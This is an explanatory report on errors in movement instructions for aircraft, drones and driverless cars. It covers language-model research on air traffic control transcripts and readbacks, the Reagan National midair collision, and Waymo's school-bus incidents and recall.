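# Safety of AI-Assisted Movement Instructions for Cars, Trains and Aircraft

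## What a movement instruction is and where it can go wrong

A movement instruction tells a vehicle, or the person operating it, where, when or how to move. Examples include an air traffic controller telling a pilot to "descend to flight level 80" (roughly 8,000 feet), a railway signaller authorising a driver to pass a red signal, and a remote worker directing a stranded driverless car to the kerb. Most of these instructions still pass between people, and many of the procedures that protect them are older than AI. Some AI systems now suggest routes to the people who manage air traffic. Language models, AI models trained to predict text, interpret controllers' speech in research tests. Automated driving systems, which do all the driving within stated limits, without a driver, act on answers from remote staff.

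Vehicles often act on an instruction within seconds, before anyone can investigate whether it was right. It therefore matters where a mistake enters and which safeguards could still catch it before the vehicle acts.

### From decision to movement

Suppose a controller wants a jet with the callsign BAW123 to descend to flight level 80, but only after it passes a waypoint called RIVER, because another aircraft is crossing underneath until then. This plan is the controller's decision, which the controller then puts into words: "BAW123, after passing RIVER, descend flight level 80." The instruction is a clearance, a controller's permission to make a stated movement under stated conditions. "After passing RIVER" is its execution condition, the part that specifies when or on what condition the clearance applies.

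The radio then carries the words (transmission), and the pilot makes them out (recognition). In a separate step, the pilot works out which aircraft the call is for, what movement it asks for, to what value, and when the movement should begin (interpretation). The pilot repeats the instruction aloud, which is called a readback, and the controller compares the readback with the instruction as spoken (check). The pilot carries out the descent (execution).

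A mistake at one stage can pass undetected through all the later ones. A pilot's readback confirms only that the pilot received the instruction correctly. If the controller has misjudged the crossing traffic, the pilot can read the instruction back perfectly and fly it exactly, and the two aircraft can still collide.

Road instructions often involve no speech. After a driverless Waymo car struck a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, California, a remote agent in Michigan directed the car to move to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. There is little to mishear in such an exchange, but the agent still has to judge the scene correctly from a distance, and the car's software has to carry out the directions safely.

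### Three roles for AI

An AI system can advise the person who gives the instruction. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, began using one such tool, SMART, around Washington on 21 September 2026. SMART draws on about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, and suggests ways to reduce delays. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, the plan is for FAA staff and local facility managers to review every suggestion before it takes effect. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reported in November that SMART covered all 22 en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports.

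Twenty-four House Democrats objected that the expansion came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford replied that the software runs apart from the systems controllers use to keep aircraft separated, though MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* notes that he named no specific benchmarks when a congressman asked for them. According to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*, the tool makes scheduling recommendations that specialists may or may not pass along, and it does not actively manage aircraft in flight. This limits what a bad suggestion can do by itself, but the suggestion can still cause harm because a changed route changes where aircraft will later be near one another. The error would be in the decision itself, so checking the instruction's wording or the readback would not reveal it.

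In the second role, AI interprets or relays the instruction, or helps to word it. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a language-model monitor for pilots' readbacks. In one of its examples, a controller tells flight CHH 7566 to hold short of runway 30L, and the pilot repeats the runway correctly but gives the callsign as "CHH 75". The monitor should mark this readback as wrong. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on composing the controller's side of realistic exchanges and found that the models often sounded like controllers without making correct decisions. It recommends keeping current models outside the control loop, where they could screen recordings, draft routine transmissions or support training simulators.

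The third role is to turn an instruction directly into steering or flight commands. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. Its software sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In this arrangement, which specialists call remote assistance, a distant person supplies information or advice and the vehicle still does its own driving. The agent's answer set the car moving even though it was not an instruction to go. There was no crash, and the investigators have yet to determine a probable cause.

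A traffic manager can discard a poor suggestion, and a controller or pilot can still stop it before it affects the aircraft. A controller may also catch a misinterpreted clearance when it is read back. When software converts an instruction directly into motion, a mistake reaches the wheels or control surfaces unless another system stops it.

### Seven kinds of error

*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for language models, made by altering correct readbacks in controlled ways. The first four rows of the table use the paper's categories and aviation examples. The remaining rows cover errors that can occur without changing the wording. The last road example is the Austin case, and the other road examples are hypothetical.

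| Error | In the air | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | "Climb flight level 250" becomes "climb flight level 350" | "Pull over in 50 metres" becomes "pull over in 15 metres" |
| Wrong addressee | BAW132 takes a call meant for BAW123 | A remote agent sends directions to the wrong car in a fleet |
| Omitted item | "Climb flight level 250, heading 270" becomes "heading 270" | "Turn left and stop at the gate" becomes "turn left" |
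| Dropped execution condition | "Climb flight level 250 before ALPHA" becomes "climb flight level 250" | "Proceed once the bus folds in its stop arms" becomes "proceed" |
| Expired or forgotten instruction | A controller sends a truck across a runway after clearing a jet to land on it | A car keeps following a detour after the road has reopened |
| Instruction from someone without authority | A stranger with a radio tells a crew to descend | A passer-by in a reflective vest waves a driverless car through a red light |
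| Correct instruction, false picture of the scene | A controller lets a pilot keep clear of a jet by sight, and the pilot is watching a different aircraft | A remote agent reports no active signals on a school bus that has them, and the car proceeds |

Execution conditions deserve close attention because they can change what an instruction authorises. "Climb to flight level 350" and "climb to flight level 350 after RIVER" use mostly the same words but authorise different things. Chang and colleagues had five controllers annotate 500 real utterances from US and European traffic, and 264 of the utterances contained a condition. Yet their scoring scheme, based on severity ratings from 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India, gives a condition half the weight of an altitude, a runway or a callsign. That may be fair on average, but some conditions are minor and others are the only thing keeping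 two aircraft apart.

One accident can involve several of these errors. The NTSB's *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026) records that a regional jet landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York on 22 March 2026 struck an airport fire truck, killing both pilots. A human controller was instructing human crews, and the published accounts mention no AI. Cooper reported for CNN that the controller cleared the truck to cross the runway minutes after telling the jet to land on it. According to PBS, the truck was cleared 12 seconds before the jet touched down. The controller seems to have forgotten the earlier instruction, though the investigation is still preliminary and has not established why the mistake happened. The second error concerned the addressee. When the controller then called "stop", a firefighter in the truck heard it but did not at first know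 who it was for.

Comparing what one person said with what the other understood can in principle reveal the first four kinds of error. Detecting the other three requires information beyond the words themselves, such as a record of which clearances are still in force, proof of who is speaking, or an accurate view of the scene.

### The radio exchange near Reagan National

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet, American Airlines flight 5342, collided over the Potomac River about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on board the two aircraft died. Before the collision, a human controller spoke by radio to human pilots, with no AI involved. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) uses recordings from the tower and both cockpits to compare, almost word by word, what the controller said with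 what reached the helicopter.

About five minutes before the collision, the controller asked the jet's crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, to make room for departures. That approach crossed the helicopter's route. Only 5 to 7 per cent of northbound arrivals had landed on runway 33 in the previous year, according to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chairwoman Homendy's testimony to Congress on the investigators' analysis. The controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, on separate frequencies, so each crew could hear him but not the other crew's replies.

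Just under two minutes before impact, the controller told the helicopter that a CRJ (the jet's type) was south of the Wilson Bridge at 1,200 feet, "circling" to runway 33. The wording was correct, but radio reception in the helicopter was poor, and its cockpit recorder captured "for runway three three", without the word "circling". That word would have signalled that the jet was about to leave the straight line of arrivals. The crew could still have worked this out from the runway number, but only with deliberate thought, and Homendy says only that the missing word might have alerted them.

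The helicopter's instructor pilot replied almost at once that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, in which a pilot agrees to watch another aircraft and stay clear of it. The controller approved, which in effect instructed the helicopter to keep clear of the jet by sight. But the jet was 6.5 nautical miles away in the dark, one of five airplanes approaching from the south, and from the helicopter they would have looked like a tight cluster of lights. The investigators concluded that the instructor pilot had not positively identified the jet and had probably picked out the wrong aircraft. This was a failure of interpretation, and the check could not reveal it because a pilot looking at the wrong aircraft would also report "traffic in sight".

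Twenty seconds before impact, with a conflict alert sounding in the tower, the controller asked whether the helicopter, callsign PAT25, had the CRJ in sight. Three seconds later he said "PAT two five pass behind that C-R-J". At that moment, one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the microphone switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "two five pass behind that". The instructor pilot replied that he had an aircraft in sight and again requested visual separation. The controller answered "vis separation".

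The reply answered the question about seeing the jet but did not mention passing behind it. A strict readback would have exposed the gap, but with less than 15 seconds left to act on it. The controller's wording was also weak by this point. FAA procedures call for a safety alert that offers the pilot an alternative course where feasible and ends with "immediately". Homendy reports a finding that a standard alert, giving the other aircraft's position and a definite instruction, could have let either crew avert the collision. She also describes a controller who had up to 12 aircraft on frequency and 29 transmissions in the last two minutes, and for whom a short question took less effort than a full alert.

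Six seconds before impact, the instructor pilot asked his colleague to turn left, saying he thought this was why the controller was asking. The jet was on the left, but the turn would have increased the distance from traffic heading for runway 1, on the right. The jet's collision-avoidance system had announced "Traffic, traffic" but gave no command to manoeuvre because the jet was too low for the system to issue one.

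The NTSB attributed the collision mainly to the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach path, its failure to review such routes and act on warnings, and the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation. The board also listed as causes the crew's ineffective visual separation, the tower team's overload, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter error, which left the helicopter above the route's 200-foot limit. It listed the blocked transmission among the safety issues, not in the probable cause. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) says that blocked transmissions and separate frequencies increased the risk. One of the board's 50 recommendations is for a way to alert controllers and crews when one transmission blocks another. Clear reception might have saved these two aircraft, but the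 route would still have taken helicopters under landing jets with no procedure to keep them apart.

### Four views on what should catch the error

One view is that a person should confirm every instruction before a vehicle acts on it. A second is that an independent monitor, a separate and usually simpler system, should block wrong movements regardless of what anyone said or understood. A third is that the developer should show before deployment that the model is reliable, using a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). A fourth is that a system should be judged by its operating record, meaning its crashes, near misses and uneventful journeys in service. The views differ on whether any check can catch an instruction that sounds right, and on whether stopping or refusing is a safe response for a vehicle that is already moving.

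## How language models get flight instructions wrong

Software needs a controller's call in the form of data before it can act on the call or compare a pilot's readback with it. In published systems, a speech recogniser usually transcribes the radio audio, and a language model then converts the transcript into a structured command, a short record with a labelled field for each part of the instruction. For the clearance "BAW123, after passing RIVER, descend flight level 80", the record would hold the callsign BAW123, the action "descend", the value "flight level 80" and the condition "after passing RIVER". A display or an autopilot that works only from this record cannot detect that a word went missing earlier.

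### From radio audio to a structured command

*Structured Command Extraction from ATC Communications Using Open and Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Mekerishvili, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures how much each step of such a chain loses, using 496 controller transmissions from a Dutch air traffic simulator. The language model, Llama 3.3, was first given transcripts that people had corrected by hand, and it filled in the fields with an F1 score of 0.91. F1, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that the model found.

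The researchers then replaced the hand-corrected transcripts with the output of speech recognisers. One recogniser, adapted to air traffic speech in earlier work, had a word error rate of 14.6 per cent, and the F1 score fell to 0.81. An off-the-shelf recogniser had a word error rate of 34.8 per cent, and the score fell to about 0.7. Part of the loss came from differences in wording, because the scoring counted "climb to" as a mistake for "climb". When the researchers accepted equivalent wordings, the scores rose to 0.95 on the hand-corrected transcripts and 0.86 with the adapted recogniser.

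Their examples show how a recogniser's mistake changes the final command:

| The controller said | The recogniser wrote | The command contained |
|---|---|---|
| "eight one november hello climb" | "eight two november hello climb" | The callsign EWG82N instead of KLM81N |
| "hello climb to flight level two five zero" | "hello cleared to fly at flight level two five zero" | "Cleared to" instead of "climb to" |
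| "resume own navigation direct RAVLO" | "resume own navigation to the right hello" | "To the right", and no waypoint |
| "direct to BUREK" | "direct to BUREQ" | A waypoint spelled BUREQ |

A program could catch the last of these errors by looking up BUREQ in a list of waypoints. The first is harder to catch because the command is complete and plausible, and only the aircraft is wrong. In the third, a waypoint's name turned into ordinary English words, and the language model extracted a direction the controller never gave.

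Mekerishvili's team found that giving the model a list of the callsigns expected in the area raised its F1 score by 0.05 to 0.07, because the model could match a garbled callsign to a flight on the list. But the model cannot use the list to tell the right callsign from the wrong one when both belong to aircraft nearby, and confusing those two is the error most likely to move the wrong aircraft.

Some errors began in the language model itself. It turned a perfect transcript of "KLM one triple nine" into the callsign KLM139 instead of KLM1999. When a controller said "KLM eight eight, correction KLM one one eight eight", it returned KLM88, the callsign the controller had just corrected. It once changed a radio frequency from 123.705 to 123.770, though nothing in the transcript explained the change. Neither wrong callsign was on the list of nearby flights, so checking the list would have caught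 both errors.

In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 1,000 transmissions from the ground-control frequencies at Singapore's Changi Airport, where the audio is less clean than in a simulator. They scored the models' interpretation of each command from 0 to 1, giving more weight to items that controllers rated as important for safety. On clean transcripts, the highest score was 0.69, by Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.1 got the action and every critical item right in 42 per cent of transmissions, the highest share of any model.

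Results were much worse with real audio. The researchers passed the output of five open-source speech recognisers to one language model, GPT-4o-mini. Its score fell from 0.45 on clean text to between 0.01 and 0.07, and its share of fully correct commands fell from 16 per cent to zero.

This drop is far steeper than the one in the Dutch test, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. The Changi test used real radio, general-purpose recognisers and a small language model. It also counted an item as correct only if at least 90 per cent of its words matched, so one wrong word could make a whole callsign count as wrong. The paper gives no word error rates for its recognisers, which would have helped to separate recognition errors from the effect of strict scoring. The test is still good evidence that a buyer can learn little from a model's score on clean text about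 how it would perform on the radio.

### Scoring an error by its consequences

An ordinary F1 score gives an error in a control unit's name the same weight as an error in an altitude. Chang and colleagues tried to correct this in the larger study of August 2026, which supplied the error categories in the previous section. They asked eight models to list the actions in the 500 annotated transmissions and mark the words each item came from. Their weights, derived from controllers' ratings, are 1.0 for callsigns, altitudes and runways, 0.8 for headings, 0.5 for conditions, 0.4 for radio frequencies and 0.2 for the name of a control unit.

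Their main score, AR-Geo, applies these weights to each action in a transmission:

$$\text{AR-Geo} = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i \log(\epsilon + m_i)}{\sum_i w_i}\right)$$

Here *i* indexes the action's items, *w* is an item's weight, and *m* is 1 if the model recovered the item exactly and 0 otherwise. The constant ε is 0.00001, which keeps the formula from taking the logarithm of zero. If the model misses the action altogether, the score is zero.

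A correct item adds almost nothing to the sum, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. A missed item adds its weight times the logarithm of 0.00001, a large negative number. The formula therefore roughly equals 0.00001 raised to the power of the missed share of the weight.

If the controller says "descend flight level 240" and the model returns flight level 250 with everything else right, a plain weighted average gives 0.68, because the correct items hold 68 per cent of the weight. The altitude holds the other 32 per cent, so AR-Geo raises 0.00001 to the power of 0.32 and gives about 0.02. This near-zero score is reasonable for an instruction that would send an aircraft to the wrong level. If the model confuses "Singapore ground" with "Singapore tower", the error affects only 8 per cent of the weight, and AR-Geo gives 0.39.

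How steeply the score falls depends on ε. With ε at 0.001, the same altitude error would score about 0.11. Chang and colleagues write that changing ε over four orders of magnitude left their published scores unchanged, which seems inconsistent with the formula. AR-Geo is therefore safer for ranking models than for judging how dangerous any one of them is. The ranking is better supported because it held up when the researchers changed the important weights by 20 per cent and when they tried a different penalty.

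AR-Geo also matches controllers' judgements more closely than the weighted average or F1. Controllers rated 200 model outputs for whether they preserved the meaning of the instruction. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with AR-Geo, 0.59 with the weighted average and 0.44 with F1. In another comparison, controllers chose between an output with more matching words and one that kept the safety-critical item. AR-Geo matched their choice 76 per cent of the time and F1 41 per cent.

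GPT-5.4 did best of the eight models when the prompt contained no worked examples, scoring 0.737 on ordinary F1 and 0.541 on AR-Geo. The AR-Geo score is lower because correct items cannot make up for a missing one in AR-Geo. GPT-5.4 was not especially bad at the important items, since its plain weighted average was 0.774, higher than its F1. By the strictest measure, it recovered every action and every item in 44 per cent of the transmissions.

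Some of the misses are less serious than they look. The annotators split "turn left heading two eight zero" into an action and a heading, but models often returned it as one piece, and the scoring counted the heading as missing. GPT-5.4 kept the number somewhere in its answer in 86 of 93 transmissions with a numeric heading. A person reading those answers would find the number, but a program that looks only in the heading field would miss it.

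Other errors affect which aircraft an instruction applies to. One transmission ended "to be level by kilnu norshuttle four five zero two", where KILNU is a waypoint and the words after it are a callsign. Claude Haiku 4.5 merged the waypoint and the callsign, and returned a climb instruction that didn't identify an aircraft. Its F1 for that transmission was 0.889 and its AR-Geo was 0.01.

The models had the most trouble with execution conditions. Across the eight models, 3,330 of 5,864 actions scored below 0.10. About half of those lacked a condition, and 22 per cent lacked a callsign, the next most common omission. Making conditions optional raised GPT-5.4's AR-Geo from 0.54 to 0.71, so conditions account for most of the gap between its two headline scores. When prompts included rules and worked examples, four of the models recovered an average of 54 per cent of the conditions, up from 19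 per cent. The rest were missing or not in the form that the scoring required.

### Recognising a dangerous readback

A model that extracts an instruction correctly may still be unable to tell a harmless slip from a dangerous one. For their second test, Chang and colleagues created 1,000 readbacks, 100 of each of ten kinds. Seven kinds contained errors and three were correct, though some of the correct ones included an "uh" or an unusual way of saying a number. The model had to label each one as correct, high risk, critical or extreme.

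The study also reports a dangerous-downgrade rate, the share of all 1,000 readbacks that a model placed at a lower risk level than the reference label. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-Plus had almost the same extraction scores (0.338 and 0.343 on AR-Geo), but their dangerous-downgrade rates were 0.459 and 0.049. Someone choosing between them on extraction scores alone would not have seen this difference. A model cannot underrate a correct readback, so GPT-4o-mini underrated 459 of the 700 faulty ones, about two-thirds. It did not necessarily miss all of those errors, because rating a critical error "high risk" also counts as a downgrade.

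A low downgrade rate can also mislead. A model that rated every readback extreme would have a downgrade rate of zero, but it would be useless as a monitor because it would flag every correct reply. Qwen-Plus chose the right risk level only 53 per cent of the time. An untrained Llama model with eight billion parameters had an even lower downgrade rate, 0.031, but chose the right level 24 per cent of the time.

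Models again did worst on dropped conditions. The three models with published results for each kind of error had F1 scores of 0.08, 0.20 and 0.38 for a missing condition, against 0.62 to 0.78 for a wrong addressee. The difficulty of noticing that something is absent can explain only part of this gap, because the same models scored 0.58 to 0.70 when the readback left out a critical item such as a heading. The researchers think that models treat a condition as a detail attached to the instruction, when it determines whether the aircraft may move yet.

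Half of the controllers rated a dropped condition as high risk, the level used in the test, while 45 per cent rated it critical or extreme. The correct rating presumably depends on what the condition protects, which a reader cannot tell from the text of a readback.

The test used equal numbers of each kind of readback, but correct readbacks are far more common in live traffic. Its results therefore cannot be used to estimate the error rate in live traffic or the number of needless alerts a controller would face in a shift. Chang and colleagues describe the test as a diagnostic tool and warn against using it to judge whether a model is ready for service. They ran it in April and May 2026, so it does not cover models released since.

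### Training that gives more weight to dangerous errors

The weights that improve a test can also go into training. In ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task, each fragment of the correct answer counts equally towards the error that the training reduces. Chang and colleagues multiplied the error on each fragment by a weight:

$$L_{\text{risk}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \, \text{CE}_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}$$

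CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gave the correct fragment a low probability, and α is the weight. Altitudes, headings, callsigns and runways received the highest weights, so a mistake on one of them changed the model more than a mistake on a radio frequency.

Without fine-tuning, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 0.109 on AR-Geo. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 0.515 and risk-weighted fine-tuning to 0.686, above GPT-5.4's score without fine-tuning or worked examples. The model recovered 21 per cent of headings exactly after ordinary fine-tuning and 68 per cent after risk-weighted fine-tuning. However, the risk-weighted model went through the training data three times and the ordinary one only twice, so the additional training may explain some of the difference.

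Fine-tuning also helped with readbacks. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on risk levels rose from 38 to 91 per cent, and its dangerous-downgrade rate fell from 0.157 to 0.083. The Llama model's accuracy rose from 24 to 94 per cent, but its downgrade rate also rose, from 0.031 to 0.080, because before training it had overrated the risk of so many readbacks that it rarely underrated any. The trained model is clearly better overall, but it still underrated the risk of 80 of the 700 faulty readbacks. The training examples covered the same artificial error types as the test, so mistakes by real pilots may be harder to grade.

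### When the model plays the controller

To issue a controller's call, a model has to work out what should happen next, rather than find the answer in words a controller has already spoken. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* tested nine models on this task. Ghazanfari and colleagues transcribed a real flight by a small Cessna around San Francisco Bay, gave each model the pilot's transmissions one at a time over 36 turns, and compared the model's replies with those of the real controller.

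Another model, GPT-5.5, scored a sample of the replies from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. The nine models averaged about 4.1 for both callsign handling and brevity, but only about 2.1 for giving the correct instruction. Even GPT-5.4, the best overall, scored 2.86 for correctness and 4.24 for callsigns. When the researchers added the transcript of a different flight to the prompt as an example, most models' replies came closer to the real controller's wording, but the overall scores GPT-5.5 gave hardly changed. The example made the replies sound more like a controller's without making the instructions better, and a pilot may be slower to question a wrong instruction that sounds like a real controller's.

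The average of 2.1 may overstate the models' performance, because GPT-5.5 received only the replies that most resembled the real controller's in each condition. But the models worked without radar, traffic positions or current weather, so some wrong answers reflect missing information rather than poor reasoning. The paper draws much the same conclusion and suggests that connecting models to live data would help more than writing longer prompts.

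Longer prompts could do harm. The researchers wrote five prompts, ranging from a brief description of the controller's role to a long set of rules, prohibitions and examples. With the longest, models began to answer with only "Roger" when the pilot needed an instruction. The model based each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so one "Roger" made another more likely. By turn 24 of one conversation, the model had given the same answer three times in a row, and it failed to end radar service and hand the aircraft over to the controllers at Hayward, the next airport.

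The researchers then replayed the flight with the real controller's words in place of the model's earlier replies. At the same turn, the model now named the right facility, told the pilot to keep the same transponder code and gave the correct frequency, 120.2. All nine models improved when given the controller's real replies. Their average score on ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how much two texts share the same words in the same order, had fallen from 0.244 under the shortest prompt to 0.159 under the longest. With the real replies, it rose back to 0.224.

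This repair identifies the cause, but a model that replaced the controller could not use it, because there would be no correct replies to copy into the history. It could work for a model that assists a human controller and receives what that person actually said. Even then, it could introduce new errors, because the real transmissions included winds and pressure settings, and models given them began adding invented figures of this kind to their own replies. Their score for avoiding made-up information fell from 2.9 to 2.4.

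A human expert scored the same 180 replies higher than GPT-5.5 had, averaging 3.79 rather than 2.89 for correctness and 3.91 rather than 3.12 overall. Both scored correctness lowest of all the criteria, so the weakness does not depend on who did the marking, though its size does. There was only one expert, who could see GPT-5.5's scores while marking. This probably brought the two sets of scores closer together, and a second expert who could not see GPT-5.5's scores might have been even more lenient.

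The pilot in the test followed a fixed script and could not object to a bad reply. Ghazanfari and colleagues believe this understates the effect of early mistakes. It might also exaggerate the "Roger" loop, because a real pilot who asked for a clearance and heard only "Roger" would normally ask again. The test covers one flight in one area, so it cannot show how often either problem would occur.

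### Turning an operator's words into drone commands

In experiments, language models have already flown small drones in response to plain requests. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, connected eleven models to the standard software that controls many open-source drones. In more than 1,000 simulated flights, eight of the eleven completed at least 90 per cent of six flying missions. Models from five companies then flew a mission they had not seen before on two real quadcopters, and all ten flights succeeded.

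Short requests of this kind work well when the numbers have one clear meaning, but "go to twenty metres" could mean twenty metres above the take-off point (usually called home), above the ground directly below, or above sea level. If a drone takes off from a field 100 metres above sea level, a height of twenty metres above sea level is 80 metres underground. Ramos Silva and Burke's system mixed altitude references, and five times it turned "20 m above home" into a command to fly below the ground. The fault was in their own code, so a language model that produced the right number could not have prevented it.

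*CARLA-Air* (2026) joins a driving simulator that measures position in centimetres, with up as positive, to a drone simulator that uses metres, with down as positive. A point five metres above the origin therefore has a height of 500 in the first and −5 in the second. If a program passed the 500 across unchanged, the drone would receive a target 500 metres below the origin. A language model that writes coordinates for such a system has to convert both the units and the sign correctly, or rely on software that does, though *CARLA-Air* does not itself test language models.

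The order of the numbers can also differ. *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025) describes a drone agent that has to convert between north-east-down and east-north-up coordinates, which means swapping the first two numbers and changing the sign of the third. *PEACE* (2026), which reports preliminary trials of another drone agent on 108 plain-language prompts, includes the request "Fly to position x=3, y=4, z=3". The request doesn't include the convention, so *z* = 3 could mean three metres up or three metres down.

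Forbidding coordinates prevents models from confusing one coordinate system with another. *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (2026) prompts models to use only relative commands, such as moving forward or down by a stated amount. However, models still have to judge from a camera image how far forward the target is, and a command with the wrong distance would also be valid.

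Commands in the wrong format are easy to count, but they may be less dangerous than valid commands that are wrong. *Taking Flight with Dialogue* counted a command as valid if it was a "turn" or a "move" with a size within set limits. One model produced valid commands only 38 per cent of the time, and a DeepSeek model kept returning its reasoning even though the prompt allowed only those two commands. Missions succeeded more often with models that produced more valid commands. However, the autopilot can reject a malformed command, but if a model writes "turn right" instead of "turn left", the command passes the same test and the drone follows it.

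Landmarks are harder to test. If an operator says "land by the bench" and there are two benches, the drone's software has to choose one, ask, or stop. *PEACE* includes prompts about finding and approaching objects, but its simulation limited them to people, cars, benches, traffic lights and fire hydrants. The trials were designed to bring out typical failures, not to measure their frequency, so they give little idea how often a drone would fly to the wrong white van when there are two, which is the same kind of mistake as picking out the wrong aircraft near Reagan National.

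Language models also had trouble supervising long missions. Ramos Silva and Burke first flew a 37.8-minute mission in simulation with a fixed script and no language model, and it succeeded. When a model supervised the same mission, six of nine attempts failed. Across the multi-step missions, the models had to keep track of the starting point, the separate legs and the condition for finishing, which were recorded only in the text of the conversation. The drone software had information only about the current leg, but its reports seemed to describe the whole mission, and the models acted on them. Ramos Silva and Burke therefore attribute part of the failures to their own tools, and they recommend that whichever component keeps the record of the mission also report its progress.

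## How driverless cars are misdirected

Most of a driverless car's instructions are signals on the street rather than words, such as a red light, a row of cones or a police officer's raised hand. The automated driving system has to notice the signal, recognise it as an instruction, and work out whether it applies to the car's own lane and for how long. The car does not read the instruction back, so a mistake usually becomes visible only when the car moves.

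### Where a car's instructions come from

Some sources of instruction bind the car, while others supply requests or information that it should weigh against what its sensors detect.

| Source | Example | Force | When it stops applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals and signs | A red light, a "ramp closed" sign | Binding | When the light changes or the closure ends |
| Cones and barriers | A row of cones across a lane | Binding | Where the closure ends |
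| Police officer | A raised hand | Binding, even against a green light | When an officer waves the car on or hands control back to the lights |
| Emergency official's message to the company | An order to keep the fleet out of an area | Binding on the company | After the period the official sets |
| Stored map | Lane layout, speed limit | Information, possibly out of date | When the road changes |
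| Passenger | A destination, a request to pull over | A request, within the law | When the passenger changes it |
| Remote assistance | An answer to a question about the scene | Information or advice | When the scene changes |

The sources that direct a driverless car often conflict. An officer can wave traffic through a red light, and cones can close a lane that the map shows as open. The car therefore has to rank its sources as well as read each one correctly.

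California lets emergency officials send driverless-car companies electronic requests that specify an area and an end time, both of which a car has to infer when an officer raises a hand. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, officials can ask a company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, and companies must answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits to driverless-car companies, explains in its *Statement of reasons for the modified regulatory text* that the direction to the fleet lasts for the period the official gives, or longer if the official extends it.

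Remote assistance formally has the least authority, because the agent only advises. The car could in principle reject an answer that conflicts with what its cameras show, but an answer can still determine whether the car moves, as seems to have happened in the Austin school-bus case of 12 January 2026.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 that morning, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped.

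An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before an answer came, another vehicle passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo's right. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind the Waymo followed.

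In *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, Shepardson (2026) reported for Reuters that the passing vehicles prompted the car to send its question. The NTSB's preliminary account puts the events in that order but does not say that one caused the other. It also does not explain why the agent answered "No", what the agent could see, or how the software weighed the answer against its own perception of the bus. The investigators are still examining this case together with similar ones in Austin, including one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route, and they intend to issue safety recommendations.

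The wording of the question may have made a mistake easier because it combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and "No" could answer either. A one-word reply also gives the software no description to compare with the scene. If the agent had replied "school bus, arms folded", the software could have checked "arms folded" against its cameras. There is no evidence yet that the wording confused this agent, who may instead have misjudged the picture.

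Waymo had already recalled its software because its cars passed school buses, but that recall addressed a different fault. (Such a recall is usually a software update, which Waymo sends to cars it owns.) Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The cars stopped or began to stop for a bus, then moved off because the software treated them as blocking the bus.

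Waymo had designed the cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. This feature had not caused the problem until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do next. Using the new predictions, the system sometimes classified the car as impeding a priority vehicle and prioritized clearing the way over keeping the car where it was. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus, then drove on before the stop arm had folded.

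Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes, according to Shepardson, but Waymo's figure includes only citations that it traced to this fault. By 17 November 2025 the company had updated all 3,067 affected cars so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over waiting for the bus.

That update changed how the software ranked two goals. It would not necessarily protect a car when a remote agent gives a wrong answer, as one did in January. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

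NHTSA's letter to Waymo about the original investigation, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), described a car that "failed to stop and remain stopped" for a bus. Remaining stopped is the harder part for these cars. In January the car detected the need to stop and did so, but it then moved while the reason for stopping still applied.

### An officer the car could no longer see

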